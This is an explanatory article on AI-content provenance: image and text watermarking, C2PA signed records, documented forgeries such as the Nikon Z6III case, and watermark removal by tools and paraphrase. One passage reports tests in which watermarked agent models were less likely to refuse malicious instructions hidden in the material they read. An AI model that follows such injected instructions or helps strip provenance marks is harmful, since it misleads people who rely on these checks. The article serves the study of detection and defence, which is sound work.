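*Towards Robust Content Watermarking* proposes varying the mark from picture to picture. The generator first makes an unmarked version, and software uses its content to choose where in the noise to put the pattern and at which step to add it. The detector works out the right place from the content of the suspect picture, so a forger who copies the pattern from a picture of a dog onto a picture of a street will probably put it in the wrong place.

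The scheme also closes a gap in how detectors read a mark. Some removal attacks push the hidden pattern *W* towards its opposite, −*W*. A detector that only measures how far the recovered noise *z* is from *W* will find no match. The new detector measures both distances and keeps the smaller:

*d* = min(average of |*W* − *z*|, average of |*W* + *z*|).

These changes work better against forgery than against removal. None of the forgeries made with Müller's method passed the detector at a 1% false-positive rate. After the removal version of that attack, the detector still found 18% of marks, compared with 1% or less for every older scheme in the test. But a different forgery method succeeded 37% of the time, and the researchers call the worst-case results unsatisfactory.

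*PGID* (2026) changes only the detector. It refines a suspect picture in stages to undo an attacker's small changes before estimating the starting noise, which can recover a mark that seemed to have gone. When checking for forgery, it treats a mark that disappears during this process as forged. Because the marks themselves don't change, a company could use this method on pictures already in circulation. Gowal and colleagues similarly note that Google can update SynthID's detector at any time but can't recall the pictures it has already marked, so a weakness in the encoder stays in all of them.

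Another option is to layer watermarks. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) combines two different kinds in an attempt to resist UnMarker. An attacker would have to defeat both, but the marks must not interfere with each other. Bulychev and colleagues found that many pairs of different schemes can be used on the same picture without much harm, but adding ZoDiac erased Tree-Ring and Stable Signature marks.

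### Traces that removal leaves

*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* found that all six removal tools it tested could defeat the watermark detector but still left traces that forensic software could find. A single forensic detector trained on the output of all six tools recognised 97.6% of that output at a target false-positive rate of 1%. The study then ran each of five tools on 150 watermarked pictures and counted how many results passed every test.

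| Removal tool and method | Mark removed | Quality acceptable | Trace not detected | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker (changes the spread of detail) | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| CtrlRegen+ (regenerates the picture under guidance) | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| WatermarkAttacker (adds noise, then cleans it) | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| NFPA (redraws the picture as the next frame of a video) | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
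| Watermarks in the Sand (repaints small patches) | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed all three tests. The software recognised WatermarkAttacker's output even though the tool removed almost no marks, so the trace comes from the processing, whether or not removal succeeds. The study did not test MarkNull or re-watermarking. Cao and colleagues built their own detector for MarkNull's traces. It worked well on some schemes but had trouble telling the faster version's output from untouched pictures.

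Innocent editing might leave similar traces. When the researchers ran clean pictures through lighter versions of the same processes, the detectors wrongly flagged 0.4% to 4% of them. The researchers did not test heavier innocent processing, so it is unclear how often the detectors would wrongly flag an old photograph restored with an AI tool.

Attackers can also adapt. The researchers got 99.97% of CtrlRegen+'s output past the existing detector by making small further changes, but a newly trained detector separated that output from clean pictures perfectly. The study also shows that, under idealised assumptions, a removal tool could leave no trace at all. For now, an attacker with access to a trace detector can adjust pictures until they pass, and the defender then has to collect examples and train a new detector.

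Many websites recompress uploaded pictures, which weakens the traces. At a 1% false-positive rate, the software recognised 96.6% of UnMarker's output after light JPEG compression but only 74.5% after stronger compression. At 0.1%, a more realistic rate for a platform that scans every upload, detection fell from 98.3% on uncompressed files to about 28% after moderate compression. An investigator with the uncompressed file can therefore detect watermark removal much more reliably than a platform with only a compressed copy.

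## Signed records of origin attached to files, from 2019

The small changes that defeat a watermark don't help an attacker forge a signed record of origin, because a signature check is exact. Adobe and others founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote such records, according to heise's *Photo news*. The standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members.

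People who have faked these records got a legitimate device to sign a false picture, so they did not have to break the cryptography. A photographer did this with a Nikon camera in September 2025, and a security researcher did it with a Google phone in August 2026.

### One photograph, from the shutter to the viewer

The record depends on hashes, which are short numbers that change if any part of a file changes, and on digital signatures. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

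A C2PA camera attaches a signed record to each picture it takes. C2PA (2025) divides the record into statements about the file, a "claim" that ties the statements together, and a signature. The record must include one statement listing what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and another containing the picture's hash. The camera can add other statements, such as its settings or location.

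Let *H* be the hash function, *P* the picture and *A*₁ to *Aₙ* the statements, one of which contains *H*(*P*). The camera computes

claim = *H*(*A*₁), *H*(*A*₂), …, *H*(*Aₙ*)

signature = Sign(private key, claim).

If a forger changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in the record. If the forger replaces that hash, the statement containing it no longer matches the claim. If the forger also updates the claim to match, the signature fails, and making a new one requires the private key. Moving a genuine record onto a different picture fails because the picture doesn't match the hash.

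The forger could still sign with a new key. To prevent this, each signature comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular product. The viewer's software checks whether the authority is on C2PA's trust list, much as web browsers check websites. C2PA introduced its official list in January 2024, and any authority that meets its certificate policy can now apply to join.

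Certificates expire, so the camera also gets a timestamp authority to sign the record with the current time. This shows that the picture and its record existed by then, and the signature remains valid after the certificate expires. A camera without an internet connection can sign immediately and get the timestamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired.

Cropping the picture changes its hash. An editing program that supports C2PA therefore writes a new record with the new hash, adds the crop to the list of actions, and includes the old record as an "ingredient". It checks the old record first and stores the result. If the photographer combines several pictures, each can be an ingredient with its own history. A prompt typed into an AI generator can also be an ingredient.

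The history can have gaps. If someone edits a file in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the old record stops matching the file. A later program can add a new record, but viewers then have to trust its signer about everything that happened in between. They also have to trust that editing programs properly checked the ingredients, meaning the files used to make the new one. C2PA's *FAQs* explain that without the ingredient's own data, a viewer can confirm only that somebody checked it.

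### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature identifies the signing key and shows that neither the file nor the record has changed since signing. Under the core standard, the signer is a device or program, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer, though a camera or program can add a statement of identity under a separate scheme.

C2PA's checking software tests only whether the record is well formed, intact and signed by a product with a certificate from the trust list. A camera that works correctly will produce a valid record of a scene staged with actors. The timestamp shows only that the picture existed by that time, so a photographer who controlled the signing could give an old photograph a new timestamp.

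| What somebody does to a signed picture | What checking software finds |
|---|---|
| Changes one pixel | The picture doesn't match its hash |
| Moves the record to another picture | The picture doesn't match its hash |
| Deletes one statement without declaring it | The statements don't match the claim |
| Deletes the whole record | No record |
| Signs a fake with a stolen key | A valid record, until someone revokes the certificate |
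| Photographs a fake on a screen with a signing camera | A valid record |

Photographers sometimes have good reason to delete a statement from a file's record, such as where they met a source. C2PA allows this if the record lists the deletion.

### Finding a record that has come off

C2PA states that it offers no protection against someone removing a whole record. Removal often happens by accident, for example when a website saves a smaller copy of a picture. C2PA's answer is to keep a second copy of the record in an online database, which it calls a repository, and to use the picture itself to find that copy.

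Before signing, the program hides a watermark with an ID number in the picture. It names the watermarking method in the record and uploads the record to the repository. Someone with a copy stripped of its record can then use a detector to read the number and request the record. C2PA maintains a public list of watermarking methods so checking software knows which detector to use.

If the picture has no watermark, the software can compute a fingerprint and search for similar ones. Because these matches are approximate, C2PA recommends that a person look at the result.

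A record recovered through a watermark is weaker evidence than one attached to the file. A smaller copy of an image doesn't match the hash in the record, so the signature can't show whether the copy has been altered in other ways. Someone could have changed a face and left the watermark readable. To check for such changes, the viewer has to compare the copy with any thumbnail or description in the record.

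Recovery also has the same weaknesses as watermarks. The MarkNull attack left the hidden numbers of most schemes close to random, and a search can't find the record without the right number. An attacker could instead give a fake the same watermark or fingerprint as a genuine photograph, so that a search returns the photograph's record. C2PA lists this threat and the reverse, in which a search attaches a misleading record to a real photograph. Researchers have forged some watermarks from a single marked picture, so both threats are plausible.

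C2PA doesn't run a central repository or require checking software to search for records stored elsewhere. A search can also reveal to the server's operator which picture someone is viewing. C2PA warns that this could put lives at risk in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain material. Recovering records is therefore most useful when they were lost by accident and nobody has attacked the watermark.

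### The Nikon Z6III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released new software for its Z6III camera that included a test version of its first C2PA signing service. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who needed people to trust their pictures. Owners registered online, and Nikon loaded a certificate onto the camera.

The Nikon Z6III has a multiple-exposure mode that can lay a new shot over an existing raw file. The camera signed the combined picture without checking where the existing file had come from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes how Adam Horshack exploited this with his two Z6IIIs, only one of which had signing turned on. He used the other camera to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then moved the memory card to the signing camera, chose that file as the first exposure, and took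 the second with the lens cap on.

The second exposure was black, so everything visible in the final image came from the camera that couldn't sign. The signing camera still signed the image, which passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check.

Horshack then wrote software to convert an ordinary picture file into Nikon's raw format. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users* reproduces his account of using it to get a signature on a picture of a pug flying a passenger jet, which he had made with Google's Gemini. The colours were wrong because he had not finished that part of the software. But the file was an exact digital copy of an AI picture, so it had none of the flaws that a photograph of a screen might show.

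The cryptography worked in the Nikon case, where a genuine key signed an accurate hash and the certificate was valid. The mistake was in the camera software that decided what to sign. The case contradicts C2PA's FAQs, which state that faking a record would require breaking current cryptographic standards.

Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, nine days after the launch, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* reported. Later that month, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service and that their existing records "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This meant that photographers who had used the feature honestly also lost their proof.

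The suspension did not stop cameras that already had a certificate from signing images. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that a camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's online service. A forger could therefore keep signing images by staying offline.

The fakes still passed in many checking tools after the certificates were revoked, because the code those tools used didn't look up revocations unless someone changed the settings. When Horshack forced the lookup, his pictures failed. Nikon switched off its own online checks, but it had no control over other organisations' tools. Horshack asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checker, to turn the lookup on by default.

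The damage was probably small, because few people used the records at the time. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that Nikon had given no date for a fix.

### Stolen keys and careless signers

C2PA's security analysis covers several other ways to get a valid signature on a false record, including stealing a private key. The thief can sign anything as the product that owned the key, but not as any other product. The fakes pass verification until the issuer revokes the certificate and the people checking learn of it. C2PA therefore advises companies to keep keys in secure hardware, use each key for only one purpose, and revoke it as soon as they suspect theft.

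Attackers may not need to steal the signing key to forge a record. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) published an AI-generated picture with a valid signature from Google's Pixel Camera app, without extracting the key. He argues that Google can't realistically fix the problem in phones it has already sold. YouTube also labelled a video of his as "captured with a camera", although no camera had filmed it. Google later appeared to remove the label, but that didn't prevent anyone from signing another fake.

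A careless signer can also vouch for things it never checked. In one of C2PA's examples, a camera maker signs only technical data from its cameras, and an attacker adds a statement about the photographer's identity. Viewers might assume that the maker had confirmed it. C2PA distinguishes statements the signing program created from those it gathered elsewhere, and it asks signers to reject types of statement they don't expect. It also asks checking tools to show the two kinds separately, but the distinction helps only if the tools display it clearly.

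A careless certificate authority can also issue a certificate to a dishonest company. C2PA noted in its analysis for version 2.0 of the standard that there were no requirements for issuing keys. It has since written a certificate policy that sets them.

### The conformance programme

C2PA's main safeguard against badly made signing products is a conformance programme, which opened in June 2025, according to the World Privacy Forum. It covers products that sign files, products that check them, and certificate authorities. A company signs a legal agreement with C2PA and submits evidence about its product, including how it stores keys and resists abuse. Accepted products appear on a public list and can get a certificate from an authority on the trust list.

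Signing products receive one of two assurance levels, which the issuing authority writes into the certificate. The level shows how confident a viewer can be that the product signs only what its makers intended. An individual copy can get a lower level than the product's design allows, for example if a particular phone can't show that its software is intact. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level.

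Buchanan chose the Pixel app for that reason. His fake carried a signature from a product at the highest level available, so the level reflects how much scrutiny a design passed and doesn't rule out a successful attack. The programme's documents do at least require makers to consider how someone might misuse a product. It is less certain that reviewers would have noticed the flaw in Nikon's multiple-exposure mode from diagrams and written descriptions, because it lay in how two ordinary functions worked together. heise's columnist suggested that members of the initiative test one another's new camera software before release. That would be more likely to find such a flaw, but competitors would have to show each other unreleased products.

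According to C2PA's FAQs, tools can still accept certificates from an interim list that predates the programme and its stricter rules. C2PA expects checking tools to mark records signed with these certificates as older, so a viewer may see two kinds of valid result for what looks like the same guarantee.

### Revoking a certificate in time

C2PA recommends that the signer store the certificate's status in the record when signing. This proves that the certificate was valid at that time, but it can't account for a flaw discovered later, so checking software also needs to look up the current status online. The Nikon case shows why it matters whether the software does this by default.

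The issuer also has to decide how much to revoke. If the date of a theft is known, C2PA's timestamps let the issuer cancel only the signatures made after it. If the flaw existed from the start, as Nikon's did, the issuer cannot use dates to separate good records from bad ones. If a certificate cannot be revoked, C2PA may have to remove the authority that issued it from the trust list, which invalidates every record that depends on that authority.

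Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 cameras and each has signed 500 photographs. If all the cameras share a certificate, revoking it cancels five million records. Giving each camera its own certificate lets the maker cancel only the 500 records from a dishonest owner's camera, but it also lets anyone see that two photographs came from the same camera. That could be dangerous for someone who photographs police violence anonymously and posts holiday pictures under their own name. The World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA acknowledged a risk to privacy and free speech in its own study of possible harms.

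### Signing inside the sensor

Apple (2026) cited both problems, forgery by compromised software and loss of privacy, when it chose not to use C2PA for Reference Image, a feature it introduced on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in September 2026. In a mode that the photographer has to turn on, the camera sensor signs the raw data before the phone's software receives it. Nikon's flaw could not arise in the same way, because the sensor cannot sign a file from a memory card.

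The raw data isn't yet a viewable picture. If the photographer wants one, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which check the sensor's signature, process the picture as little as possible, and sign the result with a signature that is the same for every user. An outsider therefore can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. Tsai (2026) notes in *Apple Reference Image* that Apple can still revoke a single picture or everything from one sensor.

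Apple also uses signed timestamps to establish the earliest and latest times a photo could have been taken. The phone collects a timestamp every 15 minutes on average and ties the sensor data to the most recent one, then requests another after the shot. If the two read 14:00 and 14:11, the photographer took the picture between those times. The gap grows if the phone has been offline.

Apple's design addresses much of what went wrong at Nikon and Google, but Apple has its own system to promote when it describes C2PA's weaknesses. Viewers have to trust Apple's servers and factory records. The feature also covers only the main camera of two expensive phone models.

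### Photographs of screens

A camera that signs images at the sensor can't stop someone from photographing an AI picture on a screen, because it signs an accurate record of whatever is in front of the lens. C2PA gives the example of a photograph of a television. The attacker reuses a genuine camera to sign a fake picture, much as a counterfeiter refills a genuine medicine bottle. Buchanan expected Apple's control over its hardware to push attackers towards this method.

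heise's columnist argued that photographing a monitor is not enough to undermine the system. A record can also show who took the picture, where and when. A picture of the US president from an unknown person in a German village has little credibility, but one that a well-known agency photographer took outside the White House has a lot. This is a good argument for news agencies, which know their photographers. It is much weaker for an anonymous witness, whose record may contain neither a name nor a place. A forger could also take the screen to the right city on the right day.

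As a more direct defence, Sony's cameras record depth information when they take a picture. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, this can show whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. The check works only on still photographs. Sony says it verifies how someone made a photograph and not "whether what the photo is claimed to show is true", so a real photograph of a crowd at one protest would still pass if someone claimed it showed another.

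Apple's servers run an AI model that scores whether raw data looks like the output of an Apple sensor, and a run of poor scores can lead Apple to revoke everything from that sensor. Gregory (2026) notes in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the analysis looks for photographs of screens. Gregory, who has worked on C2PA's guidance and helped develop specialist camera apps for journalists and human rights workers, says such apps have looked for them for some time.

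### Cameras, phones and AI companies in 2026

Camera makers sell signing mostly to professionals. In May, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations that use its EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates, adds timestamps and checks a picture's history. Sony has opened its service to individual photographers, who pay $24.99 a year for a signing licence. They can issue one shareable report a month for free, or 30 a month for $7.99. Few amateurs are likely to pay for signing when nobody has asked them for proof of origin, so most photographs from dedicated cameras will probably remain unsigned for some time.

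Nikon has also worked with the news agency AFP on a watermark that would identify a photograph after its provenance record was lost. In 2025, heise warned that such partnerships could split the market, since Sony was working with the Associated Press and Canon with Reuters. Apple's separate system has made such a split more likely.

Google has gone furthest among phone makers. Its Pixel Camera app signs photographs, and its photo editor adds records of changes. AI companies use the same standard for synthetic content. Gregory lists OpenAI and TikTok alongside Google as users, and Anthropic signs generated files where the file format allows it. Many websites still drop the records when people upload pictures.

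Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reports that users of Google's messaging app on Android can hold a finger on a picture, tap "Info" and read the record of how it was made. The app doesn't determine whether the picture is real, and it shows no history for a file without a record.

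## Watermarks in generated text, from 2022

Plain text can't carry a signed record, so a watermark has to be in the words themselves. Words leave much less room for one than pixels do, because a reader will notice a wrong word but not a small change in a pixel's brightness. Text watermarks therefore use the points where a model could write any of several acceptable words.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a way to watermark generated text in 2022. A group at the University of Maryland published a different method in January 2023. Google published the design it uses in its Gemini chatbot in 2024, and Anthropic has used a version of Google's design in its Claude models since August 2026.

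### How a model picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one, and a model typically has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the model gives every token *k* in the vocabulary a score *l*ₖ, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*l*ₖ) / (sum of exp(*l*ᵢ) over all tokens *i*).

The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the text so far is "The weather today was cold and…". The next word might be "overcast" or "grey", but almost certainly not "sugary". Suppose the model gives "overcast" 60% and "grey" 40%. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "overcast" if the number is below 0.6 and "grey" otherwise.

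Developers can adjust how random the choice of token is with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, notes that this leaves no random choice for a watermark to influence, unless the software ignores the setting.

### Keyed randomness (2022)

Aaronson's idea was to leave the probabilities alone and replace the random number with one that the holder of a secret key can compute again later. For each candidate token *i*, software feeds the key, the last few tokens and the candidate into a function that returns a random-looking number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. It then writes the token with the largest value of

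*r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ).

If the function returns 0.3 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey", then 0.3^(1/0.6) is 0.13 and 0.7^(1/0.4) is 0.41, so the software writes "grey". If the preceding words were different, the function would return other numbers, and the software might write "overcast".

Over many such choices, this rule selects each token in proportion to its probability *p*ᵢ. The token with the largest *r*ᵢ^(1/*p*ᵢ) is also the one with the smallest −ln(*r*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ. That quantity follows an exponential distribution with rate *p*ᵢ, and among several such quantities, the one with rate *p*ᵢ is the smallest with probability *p*ᵢ because the rates add up to 1. To a reader without the key, the text looks like the model's ordinary output.

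The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes *r* for each token in a passage and adds up ln(1/(1 − *r*)), which averages 1 per token in ordinary text. The total is higher in watermarked text because the sampling tended to pick tokens with a high *r*.

If the key never changes, the method makes repeated answers to one prompt more alike, because the same words lead to the same choices. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that each answer, taken alone, is still as likely as it would be without the watermark. Developers reduce the repetition by varying the input to the function.

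### The favoured-word list (2023)

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, changed the probabilities themselves. Before the model picks each token, software uses the previous one to seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. In the simplest version, the model may write only favoured tokens. If the lists cover half the vocabulary, a person who doesn't know them will use favoured tokens about half the time, so even a dozen words made up only of favoured tokens would be suspicious. But this version ruins some sentences, since the list after "Barack" may leave out "Obama".

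The practical version adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every favoured token. If δ is 2 and two words each have a 50% probability, favouring one of them raises its probability to 88%. If a word that isn't favoured starts at 99.9%, it stays above 99% even when every alternative is favoured.

To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the list at each step, counts the favoured tokens and computes

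*z* = (*s* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the passage, *s* is the number of those on the favoured list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that each list covers. Ordinary text should have about γ*T* favoured tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. So *z* is how many standard deviations the passage's count is above the number expected by chance. The usual threshold is 4, which ordinary text exceeds about 3 times in 100,000.

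If the lists of favoured tokens cover half the vocabulary (γ = 0.5), a 200-token passage would contain 100 favoured tokens on average by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the passage has 140, *z* is 40/7.1 = 5.7, and the detector reports a watermark. If someone then rewrites the passage and 112 favoured tokens remain, *z* is 12/7.1 = 1.7. About one in 22 unwatermarked passages scores at least that high, so the detector can't reasonably report a watermark.

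Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested this on 500 news-style passages of 200 tokens, with δ set to 2. The passages contained 159.5 favoured tokens on average, and the detector identified 98.4% of the passages. Those it missed were mostly predictable text, such as passages the model recited from memory. Repetition can also make the detector flag human writing. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", a person who writes the name twenty times produces twenty favoured tokens, so the detector should count each repeated pair only once.

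Kirchenbauer and colleagues also estimated how well the mark would survive word-by-word edits. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token passage is favoured and an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 of them. Each change can spoil that token and the next, so at least 600 favoured tokens remain and *z* is at least 6.3. An attacker who doesn't know the lists would do much less damage, leaving *z* at about 19. These estimates are reassuring about editing by hand, but another language model can change most of the words in a few seconds.

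### SynthID-Text's tournament (2024)

SynthID-Text, which Google published in *Nature*, uses the earlier idea of leaving the model's probabilities unchanged on average. The software draws two candidate tokens according to those probabilities. A function of the key and (usually) the four preceding tokens gives each candidate a value *g* of 0 or 1, and the candidate with the higher value advances to the next round. Each round uses new values. The default is 30 rounds with two candidates in each match, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025).

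Played out in full, that tournament would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, for each token. The software can instead calculate how a round changes the probabilities. If *G* is the total probability of all tokens with *g* = 1, a token's probability changes from *p* to

*p*(1 + *g* − *G*).

For "overcast" at 60% and "grey" at 40%, one round has four equally likely outcomes:

| *g* for "overcast" | *g* for "grey" | Chance of "overcast" after the round |
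|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |

The average is still 60%, but the winner has *g* = 1 more often than a token picked without the tournament. The detector averages *g* over every token and every round. The result should be about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for marked text. Google's released detector can classify text as "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain".

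According to *Watermarking* (2026), Google tested its SynthID-Text watermark on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings. Nemecek and colleagues note that Google ran the test itself and published only totals. The test also used the setting that leaves single responses unchanged by design, so the mathematics already predicted the result. Another setting changes the model's word probabilities and gives a stronger signal.

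It isn't clear how much of Google's text is watermarked. A game developer asked on Google's forum whether the text that programs get through the Gemini API is marked (*Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*). Google's overview mentioned only the Gemini app and website. Researchers at ETH Zurich had looked for a watermark in API text from Gemini 1.5 and found no reliable evidence of one (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, 2024).

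### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

OpenAI built a text watermark and in 2024 explained why it had not released it. Nemecek and colleagues list the reasons, including how easily people could get round the watermark. OpenAI also expected that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at its scale. If universities tested 10 million essays that students had written themselves, a detector with a threshold of *z* = 4 would wrongly flag about 300, and one with the 1% false-positive rate that many experiments use would flag 100,000.

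The third reason was fairness. People who write in a second language rely more on AI help, so detection would affect them more. The better-known finding that software which looks for a machine-like style wrongly flags non-native writers doesn't carry over directly, because a watermark detector looks for traces of a key and ignores style. But a watermark would still identify a student who used a chatbot to correct her English, which a fluent classmate wouldn't need to do. OpenAI has since signed the European Commission's code, which commits it to marking its output.

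### Text that carries little signal

All of these designs depend on the model having more than one reasonable next word to choose from. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where "Mathematica" is the only right continuation. Short answers are also hard to watermark because they contain few choices of any kind.

The formula for *z* shows how the two combine. If γ is 0.5 and *q* is the share of tokens in a passage that were favoured, the passage reaches a *z* of 4 when its length is

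*T* = 4 / (*q* − 0.5)².

| Share of favoured tokens | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 45 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 52% | 10,000 |

Halving the excess over 50% quadruples the length needed for detection. Factual text with few free word choices may therefore need to be several pages long before a detector can determine whether it is watermarked.

Light editing has a similar effect. Suppose a person writes 1,000 tokens and an AI changes 50 of them. Even if all 50 are favoured, the expected count is 475 + 50 = 525 and *z* is about 1.6. Similarly, if someone pastes the 200-token passage with 140 favoured tokens into 2,000 tokens of human writing, *z* for the whole document falls from 5.7 to 1.7. A detector could test the document section by section, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

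Nemecek and colleagues measured these effects on the public version of SynthID-Text, using two open-weight models with 8 and 9 billion parameters and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector found 39% of watermarked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On code it did little better than guessing. A randomly chosen watermarked program scored higher than an unwatermarked one 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 78% to 82% for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so there was nothing to detect.

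Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Commission's code, told Euractiv that watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, and that the threshold, discussed with major providers, was 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, a detector missed most marked prose of that length even though nobody had tried to remove the mark. Their detector used a plain average of the *g* values, and Google also distributes a trained detector that may do better. Companies may also use settings with a stronger signal, but outsiders can't tell because the settings haven't been published.

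### Claude's watermark

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic explained that Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. It compared the method to a game of Monopoly in which players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves are as random as before, but anyone who knows pi can later recognise that the game used it.

Anthropic promised watermarks from launch for models released on or after 2 August and has since added them to older models, according to its support page. The table shows the coverage on Anthropic's own services.

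| Claude models | Text watermark |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Yes |
| Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | Yes, but it may be missing if a developer changes temperature or two related settings |

Users can't switch the mark off, and it applies worldwide because Anthropic has no lasting way to limit it by region. It also covers Claude models that customers reach through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because of the exception in the second row, developers can easily avoid the mark by using the older models, without a removal tool.

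Anthropic says its detector estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text, but can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The detector also can't show that a person or another company's AI wrote something. Code generally carries less of the watermark than prose. Light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but a full rewrite will.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press offices could add an AI watermark to their own releases by having Claude tidy or translate them. The risk is real for translation, because Claude chooses every word, but smaller for proofreading, where Anthropic expects that a handful of corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. A malicious person could also ask Claude to reword somebody's article and then present the copy, which would carry a genuine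 watermark, as the original. Anyone with the published article could expose this by comparing the two.

Some users feared that the mark could identify them. Anthropic states that it carries no information about a person, organisation or chat, and the published SynthID-Text design stores no message. But a company could trace a text to a customer by giving each customer a separate key and checking which key matched. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can distinguish one shared key from many, so users have to trust Anthropic's statement.

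### Effects on quality and behaviour

The most common complaint was that watermarking would make Claude's code worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested this on their two open-weight models, comparing the watermark's effect with that of changing the random numbers. The watermark made no more difference to prose than new random numbers did. On 364 programming problems, one model solved 61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without it. The other solved 60.7% with it and 63.8% without it, a small loss that is hard to attribute to chance. Both models are small, and nobody has published a matching comparison for Claude, because outsiders can't obtain its output without the watermark.

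Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports a more worrying effect on models that act as agents, meaning that they use software tools to carry out tasks. In the company's tests of six such models, SynthID-Text changed how often they used tools correctly and made them less likely to refuse malicious instructions hidden in the material they were reading. On some models, the watermark changed behaviour more than an adjustment to temperature did.

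Lasso sells security products for AI, so it benefits if companies worry about this. Its results could still be consistent with those from the prose test. A watermark that leaves average probabilities alone will change individual decisions, and one different token in a command to a tool can matter much more than writing "grey" instead of "overcast". But changing the random numbers without a watermark would also alter some of those decisions. The finding is serious if, across many runs, watermarked models refuse less often on average than the same models without the mark.

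### The market in removers

Tools that promised to strip Claude's watermark appeared within days. The Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer built the best known in about five hours, and it had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by 19 August, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*. Meyer said he supported attribution but objected to a mark that treats authorship as all or nothing. US Google searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week.

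Few of the tools came with evidence that they worked. Many only deleted metadata or hidden characters, according to SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026), and Claude's text watermark uses neither. The confusion is understandable, because in 2025 people had found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI called a by-product of training. SC Media also reported that Meyer admitted his tool could not yet rewrite text well enough to remove a watermark in the word choice. A week later Stanciuc described a version that did rewrite text, though it still came with no guarantee.

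Anthropic had not released a detector, so neither the makers of these tools nor their users could test the result. Access is still limited to approved organisations, so casual users can't check a text themselves, much as buyers of malaria pills couldn't check a hologram. Goedecke argues that once a public detector exists, people will keep adjusting a text until it tests negative.

In published tests, the mark usually survives a few changed words but usually doesn't survive a thorough rewrite. These results support neither of the complaints users made during the same weeks. Some called the mark useless because anyone could remove it, and others called it surveillance because nobody could.

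### Paraphrase and translation

Rewriting the text works against a watermark because the new words don't depend on the key. The attacker needs the marked text and another model that adds no mark of its own, but doesn't need access to the key or a detector.

In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from attacks using 200 marked and 200 unmarked passages of 200 tokens each. For each attack, they chose the detection threshold that gave the best F1 score, which combines the share of marked texts detected with the share of flagged texts that are marked. The table gives some of the results.

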